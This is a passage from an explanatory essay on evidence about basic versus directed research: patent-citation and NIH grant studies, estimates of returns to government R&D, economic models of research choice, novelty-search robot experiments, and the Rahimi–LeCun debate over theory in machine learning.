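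Watzinger, Krieger and Schnitzer also found that the value of science-based patents was more uncertain. In an earlier version of their 2024 study, patents close to science were more often among both the most valuable and the least valuable. This is roughly the heavy-tailed pattern that the case for open-ended research depends on. But the finding concerns inventions that used science, and much of that science may have come from people with a practical problem in mind.

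The premium also leaves out what companies spend on scientists and laboratories to make use of published research, so it doesn't measure profit. Krieger and colleagues found that companies that make those investments get a larger premium. A higher share price could also reflect a patent that is easier to defend in court rather than a better invention.

### What patent citations leave out

Patent applicants cite papers mainly for the legal purpose of showing what is new in their claims, and have no duty to record where their ideas came from. Arts and Melluso's *Reliance on Scientific Ideas in Patenting* collects surveys of what inventors said they had relied on. Between 30 and 65 per cent of the patents whose inventors said they had used scientific research cited no papers. Inventors also said that roughly 50 to 70 per cent of the papers their patents did cite had not been important to the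 invention.

Arts and Melluso searched the full text of 7.7 million US patents for phrases that had first appeared in scientific papers, such as "monoclonal antibody". About 78 per cent of the patents cited no paper, but 95 per cent of those used at least one such phrase. The average phrase was 46 years old when the inventor applied for the patent, whereas the average cited paper was ten years old.

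This weakens Jones's conclusion from the citation network that discoveries find practical use within a couple of decades rather than in 50 or 100 years. Inventors cite recent papers and take the older ones for granted, just as the engineers in Hindsight did. But counting phrases probably overstates the delay. An inventor who mentions polypropylene is using a material that anyone can buy, so it seems generous to credit the chemist who first wrote the word. Choosing between ten years and 46 again raises the problem of where to start.

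The phrases also show ideas moving from technology to science. Of those found in both papers and patents, 43 per cent appeared first in a patent. For example, Immunex first described interleukin-7, an immune system protein, in a patent application in 1988, and 997 scientific papers have used the term since.

### Following grants forwards

Citations have gaps, but they allow the forward-looking test that Hindsight lacked. Li, Azoulay and Sampat carried out this test in 2017 in *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research*. They used 365,380 grants, nearly all those that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded between 1980 and 2007. The NIH is the world's largest public funder of medical research.

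| Share of grants | Patent names the grant itself | Company's patent cites a paper from the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Any patent | 8.4% | 31% |
| Patent on an approved drug | Less than 1% | 5% |

For the drug patents, the right-hand column covers citing patents in general. Much more of the visible use comes from companies reading published papers than from the patents that universities take out themselves, which politicians tend to watch. About two thirds of the grants had no visible link to a company's patent. Some of those grants surely helped in ways that patents don't record, and the economists counted only direct citations.

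Li and colleagues then asked whether practical grants did better than basic ones. Because "basic" has no agreed definition, they used several measures. Of the grants whose abstracts mentioned a disease, 35 per cent produced a paper that a patent cited, compared with 30 per cent of the rest. Grants for research on patients did no better than others. Work on simple organisms such as viruses and bacteria did almost as well as work on animals closer to humans. Grants with no disease in view were slower to gain links to patents on approved drugs, but they were still gaining them after disease-oriented grants had levelled off, so a short follow-up would have made the disease-oriented grants look better by comparison.

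Basic grants did about as well as practical ones in these results. That counts against the view that basic grants are a luxury, but Flexner would have predicted that they would do much better.

The labels may be part of the reason, since applicants have a strong incentive to mention a disease when the institutes awarding grants are named after diseases. The institutes themselves had a similar incentive. In 1955 Congress renamed the National Microbiological Institute after allergy and infectious diseases, and the story goes that a congressman had asked, "Whoever died of microbiology?" Sampat recounts this in *Taking Stock*, a review of research on NIH funding that includes several studies Sampat co-wrote.

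Comparing projects by who chose the question avoids some of this trouble. Scientists propose most NIH projects themselves, but the agency sometimes invites applications on a topic it has picked. According to Sampat, a 2020 study by Kyle Myers found that the invited projects were more productive, but that the difference disappeared once Myers accounted for the scientists and fields involved. This suggests that who chose the question mattered less than who did the work.

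### What an extra ten million dollars buys

A patent that cites a grant's paper doesn't prove that the grant was necessary, because a good project might have found another sponsor. To get better evidence of cause, economists look for funding that depended partly on luck. Azoulay, Graff Zivin, Li and Sampat found some at the NIH, where committees of outside scientists score grant applications and each institute funds its applications roughly in order of score until the money runs out. Whether an application is funded therefore depends partly on which others the institute receives, so two fields with equally good applications can receive different amounts. The economists compared what companies later patented in areas related to each field.

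Sampat reports that in their 2019 paper, an extra $10 million led to 2.3 more private patents, or about one per $4.3 million. Roughly half of the extra patents were for diseases outside the funding institute's main area. Cassius Van Slyke, who ran the NIH's first grants programme, had predicted something like this in 1946. He complained that wartime research had passed over promising leads in its hurry, and wrote that "the bypaths quite often lead to more important findings". The windfall study supports his view that research often leads somewhere unexpected, but it doesn't show whether the unexpected results mattered more. It also implies that judging a cancer grant only by cancer drugs may miss half of its effect.

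In 2025, after the government proposed cutting the NIH's budget by 40 per cent, Azoulay, Clancy, Li and Sampat studied what would have been lost if the NIH had been that much smaller in the past. They used the old scores to identify the grants that would not have been funded. Of the drugs in their data approved between 2000 and 2023, 51.4 per cent had a patent citing at least one paper from those grants. Some of these drugs might still have been developed without the grants, since a patent may cite many papers. Only about 12 per cent of the drugs had at least a quarter of their cited papers come from the grants at risk.

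### Long and flexible support

Funders can also give scientists more freedom without changing the field they work in. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American charity, supports biomedical scientists for long periods and lets them change direction. An ordinary NIH grant lasts three to five years, has more specific aims, and stops immediately if the agency does not renew it.

According to MIT News, *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prizes early in their careers and 92 who held a special NIH award for highly promising projects. The economists tracked the Howard Hughes group's work through 2006. They gave more weight to comparison scientists whose earlier records resembled those of the Howard Hughes group, then measured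 how much each group's output changed.

In the version published in 2011, the economists estimated that a Howard Hughes appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39 per cent, relative to the prizewinners. For papers in the top 1 per cent by citations, the increase was 96 per cent. The Hughes scientists also took up new subjects, judging by new keywords in their papers, and had more flops, meaning papers that did worse than their own earlier work.

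Selection weakens this comparison because Howard Hughes picks people it expects to do important work. Its judges see things that a publication record doesn't show, such as an unpublished result or an unusually good plan. If they choose well, the researchers they pick would have outperformed the comparison group even without the money. Weighting can correct for past papers and prizes, but not for what the judges knew. The blog Nintil suggests that an effect this large may be too good to be true and expresses doubt that the model would work far beyond a narrow elite.

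Even if the effect is real, the appointment combined long support, freedom to change course, detailed feedback and less paperwork, and the study can't show which of them caused it. It also doesn't compare basic with practical research, because everyone in it was a life scientist and the outcome measured was citations.

### Research under orders

During the Second World War, the US government ran medical research in almost the opposite way. The Committee on Medical Research, part of Bush's organisation, set priorities with the military and paid mainly for work on specific problems that needed quick answers. It coordinated the researchers and carried results through clinical trials to manufacturing. Drawing on a study with Daniel Gross, Sampat credits the committee with advances such as mass-produced penicillin, blood substitutes and malaria treatments, and argues that the effort shaped drug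 development for decades.

Close direction, and not only free inquiry, can evidently produce large and lasting results. But the committee drew on pre-war science, as Bush stressed, and war brings clear goals and unusual cooperation. Sampat calls the programme one data point and notes that economists have hardly studied similar later programmes, such as the War on Cancer. An official review in 1965 judged the quality of the NIH's directed contracts "considerably more variable" than that of its ordinary grants, but this was a panel's opinion rather than a measurement.

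### Returns to basic and applied spending

*The Composition of Federal R&D Spending and U.S. Productivity Growth* (Sytsma and Scott, 2026), a RAND Corporation study, is the most direct recent comparison of basic and applied research. It estimates how American productivity responds over time to changes in the mix of federal research spending. Sytsma and Scott found that increases in basic research brought the greatest returns, mainly by raising total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. The study improves on earlier national studies, most of which had to infer the effect of basic research from differences between agencies.

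In *Back to Basics*, Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde (2013) studied the research spending of French firms and found that a uniform subsidy for all research can support applied work too much and basic work too little.

However, American statistics can count use-inspired research as basic if its main purpose is new knowledge. The RAND result favours research that aims at understanding, but it doesn't show that researchers should have no practical use in mind.

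The best-known estimate of the overall return comes from Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, which they revised in December 2025. Politicians may raise research budgets because the economy is doing well, which would make research look more productive than it is. Fieldhouse and Mertens therefore searched the history of postwar research budgets for large changes that appeared to have other causes. Productivity did not clearly rise until 8 to 15 years after an increase in nondefence research, and they put the annual return at 140 to 210 per cent.

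A rough calculation explains the size of the return. By their estimate, 1 per cent more nondefence research capital (the accumulated value of past research) directly raises output by about 0.06 per cent. That capital has averaged 3.9 per cent of GDP, so 1 per cent of it is worth 0.039 per cent of GDP. Dividing 0.06 by 0.039 gives about 1.5, so each extra dollar of research capital adds about $1.50 to output every year. The return is so high partly because the government has accumulated little research capital relative to the size of the economy.

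Fieldhouse and Mertens found no reliable lasting gain from defence research. This does not show that basic research is more productive than development, even though defence money went mostly to development and nondefence money leaned more towards basic research. Military work is often secret, which stops other people from using it, and its benefits may take longer than 15 years to appear. Also, most of the added nondefence money went to NASA, whose best-known project had an unusually definite practical goal, to land people on the Moon.

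The Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on the cost of policies, leaned heavily on these estimates in Campbell, Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Economic Effects of Federally Funded R&D*. They considered an extra $30 billion a year for nondefence research over ten years. The answer depends a great deal on when one stops counting:

| GDP gained per federal dollar (in present value) | After 10 years | After 30 years |
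|---|---|---|
| Government borrows the money | $0.48 | $3.57 |
| Government cuts other spending | $0.35 | $3.82 |

A politician who judged the policy after ten years would conclude that it had failed. The 30-year figures are averages of two methods that give very different results. If the government borrows the money, treating research as a stock of capital gives $5.15 per dollar, while adding up the effects of researchers, training and equipment gives $1.98. Most of the gains go to the public rather than the Treasury, so even after 30 years the policy would have increased the deficit by between 11 cents and $2.32 for each dollar spent.

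National estimates like these include benefits wherever in the country they appear. But Clancy points out in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that they rest on about 70 years of history in a single country. Data on firms provide many more observations. In *Public R&D Spillovers and Productivity Growth*, Dyèvre (2024) studied American firms from 1950 to 2020, relying partly on differences in leniency between patent examiners. He found that a 1 per cent fall in the public research that spilled over to a firm lowered its productivity growth by 0.03 to 0.08 per cent. It is reassuring that such a different method also finds a benefit.

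Public money also seems to attract private research money rather than replace it, though estimates differ. The Congressional Budget Office expects an extra federal dollar to bring in 25 cents of other research spending. IPP's *From Public Labs to Private Firms* reports 0.81 euros of private spending for each euro that one French programme spent on university research.

Some of the benefit goes abroad. *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth* covers 69 foreign economies and estimates that an increase worth 1 per cent of the federal research stock raises their productivity by about 1 per cent after 12 years. For a similar increase, Fieldhouse and Mertens found an effect of about 0.2 per cent in the United States, including indirect effects. An effect five times as large abroad as at home is hard to believe without more evidence, though poorer countries may have more to gain from published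 science.

### What this means for the case for open-ended research

These numbers give some support to the claim that open-ended inquiry produces the largest changes. Inventions close to science vary more in value, scientists with long and flexible support seem to have more big successes, and basic research appears to raise productivity most. But no study here compares how many of the largest successes came from research with no use in view and how many came from research like Pasteur's. There is good evidence for seeking understanding, weaker evidence for letting researchers choose freely, and almost none on whether they should ignore usefulness.

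Reviewers can predict the results of research to some extent. Sampat reports a 2015 study by Danielle Li and Leila Agha, in which NIH projects with better review scores produced more papers, more highly cited papers and more patents, even after allowing for the applicant's reputation. A later analysis of the same data found that the scores were much less predictive for projects close to the cut-off, where decisions are hardest. Reviewers can probably tell a strong proposal from a poor one, but they are much worse at ranking the good ones, and the windfall study suggests that nobody can predict which disease a good one will help.

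Reviewers may be too cautious. Sampat describes a 2025 study by Greenblatt and Azoulay, who found that scientists doing riskier work had a harder time renewing their NIH grants, especially if they were new. This finding supports protecting some money from the usual process, but neither it nor the returns to national spending are enough to determine how much. To set the share, a funder would need to know what the next dollar of each kind of research would produce, and at what point basic research would lose its advantage as its budget grew. The Federation of American Scientists' *Research Agenda* argues that evaluators rarely establish rigorously even what would have happened without a given funding decision.

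Patent and productivity statistics also leave out much of what research is for. The navy could have saved lives by testing its limes against lemons, but lemons can't be patented, and healthier Arctic explorers would not have shown up in national output. Galileo's discovery of Jupiter's moons changed how people understood their place in the universe, and patent citations don't measure that either.

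## Models of how to search

Economists and computer scientists have used models to work out when open-ended research is the better choice, given assumed costs, odds, returns and delays. A funder can use these models to think about how to divide a budget, a question that records of patents and grants can't settle. The answers are only as good as the assumptions, but they help a funder see which numbers are worth arguing about.

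### Why companies do too little basic research

In 1959 Richard Nelson, an economist at the RAND Corporation, argued that companies left to themselves will do less basic research than society needs. A company pays for a project if it expects to earn more than the project costs. But much of the benefit of basic research goes to other people who use the findings, so a project can be worth more to society than it costs and still lose money for the company.

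Nelson illustrated the uncertainty with a story about Pasteur, who accidentally gave some chickens a weak strain of chicken cholera. They fell ill and recovered. To avoid wasting them, he later gave them a fresh culture that should have killed them, but they stayed healthy. He then changed his plans to find out why. Nelson thought basic researchers should be free to change direction like this, but a company that allows this can't predict which of its products will benefit, if any. He therefore expected private basic research to come mostly from companies with many kinds of product, since an unexpected finding is more likely to be useful for one of them.

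Arrow (1962), another economist at RAND, offered a more general theory in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, starting with risk. In principle, a company should back any project whose expected return beats the market rate, however widely the possible results vary. But companies shy away from large risks, and they cannot buy insurance against a failed invention, because a fully insured inventor would have little reason to succeed. A large company can insure itself by running many small projects, though Arrow considered this an imperfect solution.

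Knowledge is also hard to sell. A buyer can't judge what information is worth without seeing it, and after seeing it no longer needs to pay. Patents only partly solve this problem. Arrow imagined a discovery that some metal resists high heat. To collect its full value, the discoverer would have to charge everyone who used the metal for its heat resistance, any inventor who tested similar metals because of the result, and everyone who benefited from that inventor's work. Basic research is the hardest to profit from, because its results are useful only to other researchers and inventors.

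Arrow's algebra suggests that the problem is worse for large advances. Suppose a product costs $10 to make and competing manufacturers sell it for $10. An inventor who cuts the cost to $9 can charge a royalty of $1 a unit. The price stays at $10, and the inventor collects the whole benefit. An inventor who cuts the cost to $1 may earn most by charging a royalty of $5 and letting the price fall to $6, because more people will then buy. Customers get the other $4 of the $9 saved on each unit. So if a few discoveries yield most of the value of research, the people who pay for them probably collect a smaller share of the benefit than the people who pay for modest ones.

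Arrow concluded that governments, or other bodies that don't depend on profit, would have to finance research. The high returns that economists have since measured for public research fit his argument. But his argument supports subsidising knowledge that other people can use, whatever the researcher's motive. Pasteur's findings about microbes spread as freely as Maxwell's equations, so by Arrow's reasoning both had the same claim to public money.

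Some companies do pay for basic research, and the theory has to account for them. Rosenberg (2009), in *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?*, first published in 1990, put the federal share of American spending on basic research at about two thirds, the lowest in about 20 years. AcaWiki's summary lists several reasons why companies contribute. Established companies can afford to wait a long time for a return. Others do basic research by accident, when an applied project turns up something fundamental. (Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson of Bell Labs won a Nobel prize after a persistent hiss in a radio antenna turned out to be radiation left over from the early universe.) Taking part in research may also be the best way to keep up with other scientists' work. Companies whose main customer is the government can also use basic research to advertise their competence.

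These reasons qualify the theory but don't refute it, because each describes a benefit that the company keeps. The reasons may not be very strong, either. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, in *Killing the Golden Goose?*, found that large firms appear to value patents but not the scientific capability that leads to them.

Nelson (2006) later wrote, in *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, that neither he nor Arrow had properly understood a deeper problem with describing the uncertainty of research as a tidy set of probabilities. Researchers often had not even imagined the path their work would take, so they could hardly have assigned a probability to it.

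### Exploring and exploiting

Arrow also recommended beginning research with a wide variety of studies, since nobody knows much at the start about which will succeed, and dropping the less promising ones as results come in. Decision theorists describe this kind of choice as a trade-off between exploring (trying something uncertain to learn about it) and exploiting (using what already works).

A small invented example shows what exploring costs and what it buys. A laboratory has a method that solves half of the problems it tackles. Somebody proposes a new method, which has a 20 per cent chance of solving every problem and otherwise solves none, and a single try is enough to find out which. If the laboratory has n problems left and sticks to the old method, it expects to solve 0.5n of them. If it tries the new method once and then uses whichever is better, it expects to solve

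0.2n + 0.8 × 0.5(n − 1) = 0.6n − 0.4.

Trying the new method is better when more than four problems are left. It lowers the expected number of solutions from 1 to 0.8 when two problems are left, but raises it from 50 to 59.6 when 100 are left. The new method is probably useless in both cases, but if it works, the laboratory with 100 problems has more of them left to use it on.

Arrow also saw that a funder can sensibly drop the weaker projects only if the results of every project are available to everybody deciding what to do next. Competing companies, however, have good reasons to keep their results secret.

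### Long shots and deadlines

In the laboratory example, one try settled the question. With heavy-tailed returns, a funder can try many times and learn very little.

A directed project might succeed half the time, be worth 1 if it succeeds, and take one year. An undirected project might succeed one time in 100, be worth 100 if it succeeds, and take 20 years. Their expected values are 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and 0.01 × 100 = 1, so a funder who cares only about expected value should prefer the undirected project.

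Most undirected projects produce nothing. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that all n fail is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 90 per cent for ten projects and 37 per cent for 100. A funder would need about 300 projects to have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. A national government can afford to fund that many, but a small charity that backs ten will probably see them all fail, even if it chose well.

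Failures are also weak evidence of whether the funder was right. If the true chance of success were 1 in 300, an undirected project would be worth only a third as much on average as at 1 in 100, and the directed project would be the better choice. The chance that 100 such projects would all fail is about 72 per cent, compared with 37 per cent if each had a 1 in 100 chance of success. A hundred failures in a row would be common in either case, so the funder could not use them to tell a good programme from a bad one. This makes Nelson's complaint about tidy probabilities more serious, because the funder doesn't know the odds at the start and can't learn them quickly from experience.

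Delay matters too. A result can arrive too late because someone else has solved the problem, or because the technology it would have improved is obsolete. Let h be the chance, each year, that this happens. A result that takes t years is then still useful with probability (1 − h)ᵗ. The undirected project is better if

1 × (1 − h)²⁰ > 0.5 × (1 − h).

Dividing both sides by (1 − h) gives

(1 − h)¹⁹ > 0.5, so h < 1 − 0.5^(1/19) ≈ 0.036.

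The undirected project therefore wins only if the yearly risk is below about 3.6 per cent. If it took 5 years instead of 20, the condition would be (1 − h)⁴ > 0.5, and it would win at any risk below about 16 per cent. The same method gives the threshold for other cases:

| Undirected project | Wins if the yearly risk is below |
|---|---|
| Worth 100, takes 20 years | 3.6% |
| Worth 200, takes 20 years | 7.0% |
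| Worth 100, takes 10 years | 7.4% |
| Worth 100, takes 5 years | 16% |

Halving the delay helps slightly more than doubling the prize. To get the 16 per cent threshold without shortening the project, a funder would need a prize about 13 times as large. Two funders can agree about the value of basic research and still make opposite choices because they expect different deadlines. AI researchers disagree partly for this reason.

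The example favors the undirected project by assuming that both projects need the same amount of resources. If the main resource is a researcher's time, 20 years would be enough for 20 directed projects with a total expected value of 10, and the undirected project would be the worse choice even without a deadline. However, a laboratory may run out of good directed projects long before 20 years are up, and an undirected project may teach people something useful even when it misses the large prize.

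### A robot in a maze

The discussion so far has treated an undirected project as a lottery ticket with fixed odds. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, then computer scientists at the University of Central Florida, went further and claimed that ignoring a goal can make people more likely to reach it. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), they tested this with a simulated robot in a maze.

The robot has six sensors that measure the distance to the nearest wall and four that work as a compass pointing to the exit. A small neural network turns their readings into steering and speed. A program searches for a network that can drive the robot to the exit. It starts with a population of simple networks, gives each one a fixed time in the maze, scores it, and breeds new networks, with random changes, from the highest scorers. It stops when a robot reaches the exit or after testing 250,000 robots.

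Lehman and Stanley compared two ways of scoring and kept everything else the same. The goal-based score measured how close the robot was to the exit when its time ran out. The other method, novelty search, measured how far the robot had finished from the places where other robots had finished. For a robot that ends at point x, the score is

novelty(x) = (1/k) × (sum of the distances from x to its k nearest neighbours),

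where the neighbours come from the current population and from an archive of earlier robots that did something unusual. A robot that stops in a crowded corner scores badly, and one that stops where no robot has stopped before scores well, wherever the exit happens to be. As a check, they also tried giving out scores at random.

| Maze | Novelty | Closeness to exit | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
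| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | Not tried |

Both methods always solved the medium maze, but novelty search needed 18,274 trials on average and the goal-based search needed 56,334. In the hard maze, aiming for the exit worked no better than scoring at random.

The goal-based search failed because the hard maze has dead ends that are close to the exit but walled off from it. Suppose that one of them stops 2 metres short of the exit, while the correct route first leads to a bend 8 metres from it. A robot that drives into the dead end scores higher than one that has learned to reach the bend, so the program discards the second robot, although it is much closer to a solution. Novelty search avoids this problem because once several robots have stopped in the dead end, another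 one that stops there scores almost nothing. The program then favours a robot that reaches the bend, and later one that gets past it.

Lehman and Stanley use the term "stepping stones" for intermediate achievements, such as reaching the bend. Their everyday example is the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when people pull their fingers apart. To get free, they first have to push their fingers further in.

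A harder test gave a similar result. They evolved networks to control a simulated two-legged robot for 15 seconds, rewarding either the distance it travelled or new ways of moving. Over 50 runs, novelty search produced robots that walked 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 metres for the distance-based search. Its best robot walked 13.7 metres, twice as far as the best from the distance-based search. Rewarding distance favours robots that fall forwards as far as possible, which doesn't lead to walking. Rewarding novelty eventually exhausts the new ways of falling, and robots are then rewarded for staying upright because that is new.

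### From mazes to research funding

Stanley and Lehman's *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015) applies this idea to science, education and art. *Novelty Wins, “Straight Toward Objective” Loses!* (Hersh, 2015), a mathematician's favourable review, explains how the book extends its argument from robots to research funding. The book argues that researchers can head straight for a goal that is already within sight, but that measures of progress towards a more distant one will probably mislead them, so funders should then support whatever looks new and interesting. Another review, *[Book Review] Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, gives the example of someone who decided to build a computer a thousand years ago. That person would hardly have begun by inventing the vacuum tube, which came from research on electricity and radio and later became an essential part of early computers.

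Applying the maze results to science relies on a further claim. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* claims that the more ambitious a goal is, the less useful it is to measure apparent progress toward it. This is plausible. William Bourne's design for a telescope went wrong partly because he followed a reasonable sign of progress, the size of the image. But the maze experiments give the claim only limited support, because they differ from research in several ways.

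The experiments tested a way of scoring, which is different from having a goal. A person who wants to leave a maze can notice a dead end and walk away from the exit for a while without giving up on leaving. The program could not do this, because it judged every robot by its current distance from the exit. A funder who demands measurable progress every year makes the same mistake, but can avoid it by setting a distant goal and letting researchers take detours, roughly as the Air Force did with NAVAHO.

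The score was also crude. A commenter on the second review objects that a search with a good estimate of the remaining distance can solve mazes efficiently. In this maze, measuring distance along the corridors instead of through the walls would have removed the trap. Lehman and Stanley could fairly answer that somebody has to know the maze to measure it that way, and that nobody has a map of an unsolved scientific problem. But researchers often have part of one. Nelson argues that strong science widens the area in which an inventor can tell promising paths from probable dead ends. Carlo Manzini, for example, used Kepler's theory to choose among telescope designs before grinding any lenses. If Nelson is right, basic research is valuable partly because it makes directed research work better.

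Novelty search also had some help. Lehman and Stanley defined a robot's behaviour as the place where it finished, a sensible choice if you know that the task is to reach a place. *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* points out that choosing what counts as behaviour requires knowing in advance which features matter, though not how they matter. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the exit and searched for new distances, the program solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs, because it could no longer tell the dead end from places elsewhere in the maze that were equally far from the exit. They also checked whether each robot had reached the exit. Science has no such automatic check, and visitors from the Royal Society mistook the radio waves David Hughes showed them for ordinary induction.

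A maze is also small, and its walls limit how differently a robot can behave. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls, novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs. A robot could now finish somewhere new by crossing the empty space in a slightly different direction, without learning anything about corridors. Cuccu and Gomez (2011), in *When Novelty Is Not Enough*, used a task with many more possible solutions and found that selecting for novelty alone had no advantage over selecting for performance. Gomes (2013), who studied swarms of robots, notes that novelty search can spend much of its effort on new behaviour that doesn't help solve the task. Scientists have far more options than any of these robots, and a paper can easily be new without being useful.

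Running a trial in a simulation also takes few resources. Novelty search needed about 35,000 trials, on average, to solve the hard maze. That is as many trials as the NIH funded grants in between two and three years of the period that Li and colleagues studied.

Finally, many practical goals do have stepping stones that people can see. John Smeaton improved Newcomen's engine by changing its proportions and measuring how much coal it burned. Thomson's formula showed the cable company that a thicker cable would carry messages faster. In both cases, a measure of progress pointed in the right direction.

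The book accepts that "objectives are well and good when they are sufficiently modest", which covers examples like these. But it is hard to know which goals are modest before anyone has tried to reach them. Landing people on the Moon seemed extremely ambitious in 1961, yet engineers planned it and did it within nine years. If every planned success is called modest after the fact, no evidence could count against the book's argument. To use the argument, a funder would need a way to recognise deceptive goals in advance, which the maze example doesn't provide.

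Lehman and Stanley were more cautious in their original paper. They warned against concluding that novelty search is "better" than pursuing an objective, and described it as one more tool.

### Combining novelty with a goal

Later work has mostly tried to combine novelty search with goal-based search. Novelty search doesn't reward improving a solution once it finds one, so Lehman and Stanley suggested using it to find a rough solution and then refining that with a goal-based search. They also report that the roboticist Jean-Baptiste Mouret repeated the maze experiment in 2009 with a different algorithm. The search found solutions fastest when it rewarded only novelty, and found more exact ones when it also rewarded closeness to the exit.

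Cuccu and Gomez found that novelty could improve a goal-based search by keeping the population varied, even where novelty alone gave no advantage. A varied population is less likely to all end up in the same dead end. Another approach sets a minimum standard and rewards novelty only among the candidates that meet it, which might have kept the robots inside the maze after the walls were removed.

Quality-diversity algorithms sort candidates by the kind of behaviour they show and keep the best one of each kind. A clumsy robot with an unusual gait therefore competes only against robots that walk in a similar way, and if it outperforms them, it can survive long enough for the program to improve it. A funder could similarly give unusual proposals their own budget and rank them against each other, so that they don't have to beat well-developed proposals in established fields.

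## How AI researchers have argued from this history

AI researchers have cited the telescope for opposite purposes. In 2017 Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer then at Facebook, used it to defend engineering that nobody could fully explain. David Bau, whose university lab studies the inner workings of these networks, used it in 2025 to defend research with no practical purpose. Both arguments depend on what happened in the 1600s and on how closely the development of AI resembles it.

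### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, accepted an award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for an old paper he wrote with Ben Recht. Synced (2017) reported that he told the audience, "Machine learning has become alchemy." He meant that the field had many techniques that worked but few explanations of why.

LeCun called the charge insulting and wrong in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He argued that engineers have almost always built things before anyone had a theory of them. He wrote that the lens and the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the airplane before aerodynamics, radio before information theory, and the computer before computer science. He thought this happens because theorists prefer simple phenomena and study complicated ones only once they matter in practice.

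LeCun also warned that insisting on theory had already done harm. Training a neural network means adjusting it to reduce a measure of its errors. For some simpler methods, this measure is convex, meaning it has only one valley, so a program that keeps going downhill will reach the lowest point. For a neural network, the measure has many valleys, and nobody could guarantee that training would end in a good one, although it usually did. According to LeCun, researchers still abandoned neural networks for more than ten years in favour of methods they could prove things about. He compared them to someone who looks for lost car keys under a street light, knowing that the keys are somewhere else. His list of inferior methods included "random feature methods", a criticism of the paper that had just won the award.

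Some evidence supports this warning. A commenter on *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* describes statistical learning theory as "anti-helpful" in predicting the success of deep networks. The theory is meant to predict when a program that has learned from examples will do well on new ones, and its standard results gave little reason to expect much from very large networks. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun recalls that nearly every speech recogniser on mobile phones used a neural network within 18 months of the first papers showing an improvement. Such a fast change suggests that people had undervalued the method. But computers had also become much faster and collections of data much larger, so neural networks might not have succeeded sooner even if every theorist had liked them.

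In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical methods are important because they speed up the field and fix immediate problems. He wrote that "math for math's sake won't help" and that the real problem was teaching. He thought LeCun had probably become good at building networks by running more experiments than almost anyone else. Newcomers could not learn this skill easily, he argued, because experts talked about entire models instead of small parts. He wanted experts to share what they knew through simple experiments and theorems.

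In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), he and Recht explained that they were asking for "better empiricism, not more mathematical theories". They wanted researchers to run controlled experiments, as physicists do, instead of trying things until something worked. One of their examples was gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly makes small changes to a network's settings to reduce its errors. Because practitioners redesign their networks until gradient descent works well on them, another method may fit the training examples faster but do worse on new ones. Someone who didn't know this could easily conclude that gradient descent has special powers.

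Another example from the talk had a duller explanation. Training had failed after someone changed how a program rounded numbers. A colleague found that the change had turned a setting of 0.999 into 1. The training method, called Adam, divides by

1 − βᵗ,

where β is that setting and t is the number of steps so far. When β is 1, the method divides by zero. Rahimi and Recht accepted that this was just a software bug, and less serious than cases in which adding up the same numbers in a different order led to a very different network. Still, a bug like this is easier to find if people test one part at a time. *Google AI Expert* reports that Rahimi and several colleagues later proposed doing so routinely, by removing parts of a new algorithm one by one and checking whether it still worked.

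The history of scurvy supports both men. The navy replaced lemons with limes partly because of a theory about acid, the kind of mistake LeCun feared. But a surgeon could have caught it with a simple experiment of the sort Rahimi wanted, by repeating Lind's trial with both fruits. The two men disagreed less than their tone suggests. *Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering* (2017) argues that LeCun raised good points about engineering but ended up disputing claims Rahimi never made.

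*Looking for car keys under the streetlight* accepts LeCun's metaphor for practical work, but not for research that aims at understanding. Someone who wants to map the ground, rather than find the keys, can sensibly start where the light is good and move outwards. Kepler did this when he worked out why lenses blur by studying a globe of water, which is simpler than a telescope. A commenter on the essay suggested that the people under the streetlight may instead be practitioners who chase better scores on standard tests, since tiny changes to an input could make their networks fail dramatically.

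### Is LeCun's history right?

LeCun is right about spectacles, which came long before an adequate theory of lenses, but mostly wrong about the telescope, because Kepler had already explained how a lens focuses light.

For everything on LeCun's list, we can find one theory that came later and another that came earlier:

| Invention | A theory that came later | A theory that came earlier |
|---|---|---|
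| Telescope, 1608 | Kepler on the telescope, 1611 | Kepler on how lenses focus, 1604 |
| Steam engine, 1712 | Carnot on heat engines, 1824 | Torricelli on the vacuum, 1643 |
| Airplane, 1903 | Ludwig Prandtl on wings, 1918 | George Cayley on lift and drag, 1809 |
| Radio, 1890s | Claude Shannon on information, 1948 | Maxwell on electromagnetic waves, 1865 |
| Electronic computer, 1940s | Jack Edmonds on efficient algorithms, 1965 | Alan Turing on computation, 1936 |

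A theory that came before an invention didn't necessarily contribute to it. Lipperhey probably never read Kepler, and we don't know whether Newcomen had heard of Torricelli. But Marconi's equipment came directly from experiments that physicists had done because of Maxwell's theory. Whether LeCun's "almost always" is right therefore depends on which theory he chooses, much as the result of a study like Hindsight depends on how far back the investigators look.

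Engineers often start from an old theory and build something before there is a new theory to explain it. Deep learning is a good example. Gradient descent is ordinary calculus, and researchers knew why each small step should reduce the errors, but they could not explain why the finished network did so well on examples outside its training data.

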